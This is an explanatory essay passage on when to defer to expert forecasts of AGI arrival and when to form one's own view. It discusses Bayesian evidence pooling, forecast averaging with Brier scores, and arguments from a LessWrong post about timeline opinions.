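In everyday use, "deferring" can mean either adopting someone's probability or treating it as new evidence, and a commenter on the same post noted that the two can have opposite effects. Suppose a client who is 95% sure of a claim meets an expert who is 80% sure. Adopting the expert's probability lowers the client's to 80%. But if both started from even odds and their evidence is entirely separate, the client should multiply their odds of 19 to 1 by the expert's 4 to 1, which gives 76 to 1, or nearly 99%. So the client needs to know how much of the expert's evidence they have already seen.

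The case for adopting an expert's forecast is strongest when the expert has seen everything the client has and more, and reasons at least as well. The expert has then already considered the client's evidence, so averaging the two forecasts counts that evidence twice and reintroduces the client's mistakes.

Suppose an expert's date for AGI is typically wrong by 10 years and a beginner's by 20. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the beginner's date a weight of one-fifth, and the typical error falls from 10 years to about 9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the beginner's date is zero. A beginner's own forecast therefore adds little accuracy at best, and probably adds none if the beginner learned about AI from the expert's writings.

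A client sometimes has evidence the expert lacks. For example, an official may know that a government plans to restrict chip exports. It would be better for the official to tell the expert about the plan and ask for a new forecast than to adjust the old one alone, since the expert can better judge how the plan would affect the date.

Experts can also know more than anyone else and still be bad at predicting the distant future. Meteorologists have far better data and computers than the public, yet Neyman notes that their models do worse than historical averages for dates more than ten days away. Someone wondering about rain should therefore trust the forecast for tomorrow, but for a day next month should look up how often it rains at that time of year. AI specialists may have a similar limit, but AGI has no equivalent of the historical average, so a client who rejects the specialists still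 needs another way to choose a date.

A client must also work out which person is best informed. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, stresses that there is no neutral way to defer. Choosing superforecasters means valuing their records and calibration, while choosing the heads of AI companies means valuing inside information. Garfinkel thought deferring was reasonable for people who hadn't yet studied the arguments, but those people are the least able to tell which expert to defer to. They can look at indirect signs, such as financial interests and past forecasts, but they will usually still be left with several well-informed people who disagree.

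The LessWrong post describes a half-joking idea of assigning each side of a die to a different forecaster and planning a career around whichever timeline comes up. Averaging the forecasts always gives an expected Brier score at least as good as picking one at random. For example, if the forecasts are 5%, 20% and 60% and the event happens, picking at random has an expected score of 0.57, while the arithmetic mean of 28.3% scores 0.51 (lower is better). If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.13 and 0.08. A client who can't choose between the experts can therefore defer to all of them by averaging their forecasts.

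### The case for a view of one's own

The LessWrong writer used to see no point in forming an opinion about AI timelines, reasoning that Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter, had spent thousands more hours on the question and had better information. Improving on their forecasts seemed very unlikely. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* rejects that conclusion, though it doesn't claim that a beginner would be more accurate. The writer ranks four approaches from worst to best: deferring blindly to bad sources, deferring blindly to better ones, deferring after thinking about the arguments, and learning to judge the technical questions oneself.

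One of the writer's reasons is that someone who adopts an expert's date without understanding the reasoning can't update it when a new model comes out. They have to wait for the expert to speak again, because they don't know which results the date depended on. A client could partly solve this by asking in advance which results would change the date. But experts can't foresee everything, and a client who understands why Cotra expected slow algorithmic progress can correct her date when progress turns out to be fast.

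Mass deference also harms everyone else. If all Metaculus users copied the current forecast, it would never change, whatever the news. Someone who forms an independent impression may gain little accuracy but give the crowd information it would otherwise lack. This is a good reason for many people to form their own views. They can still act on the better-informed forecast if they keep it separate from their own estimate, as Ben and Chloe could.

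The writer adds that people who work on AI need to understand why experts expect what they do, and that debating whom to trust can be a way of avoiding the subject while feeling rigorous and humble. This seems right for a researcher choosing between projects, but less convincing for an official who needs a date for one decision. The writer also says that learning enough "surely doesn't take that long". A few weeks of study may be enough to follow the arguments, but a beginner would spend most of that time reading the people at the top of Clarke's survey, and would probably end up with a version of their views.

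People who favour independent judgement often say that experts have sometimes been badly wrong and that outsiders noticed first. Branwen, for example, saw the importance of scale before most professional researchers. But reasoning from first principles has also produced many confident errors, such as Yudkowsky's early dates, and people tend to remember the outsiders who were right. The LessWrong writer agrees that pure first-principles reasoning usually fails worse than deference, and that hardly anyone proposes working out a timeline without reading other people's forecasts.

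Group loyalty can lead people to reject experts as well as defer to them. A commenter on the post about reporting timelines described "anti-deference", in which people reject an expert because the expert disagrees with their group. For example, if nobody in AI safety takes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus seriously, hearing him say that current methods can't lead to AGI may even make them expect it sooner. The commenter thought people in AI safety also ignored whole fields that might be relevant to timelines, such as the history of technology.

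Others think AI timelines get too much attention. *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to* argues that if each new model changes someone's plans, the plans probably weren't robust enough, and that the person should look for work that makes sense across a wide range of dates. This is good advice for anyone who has such an option, but some decisions depend on the date. A student choosing between a six-year doctorate and a job now has good reason to care whether AGI has a 10% or a 50% chance of arriving before they graduate.
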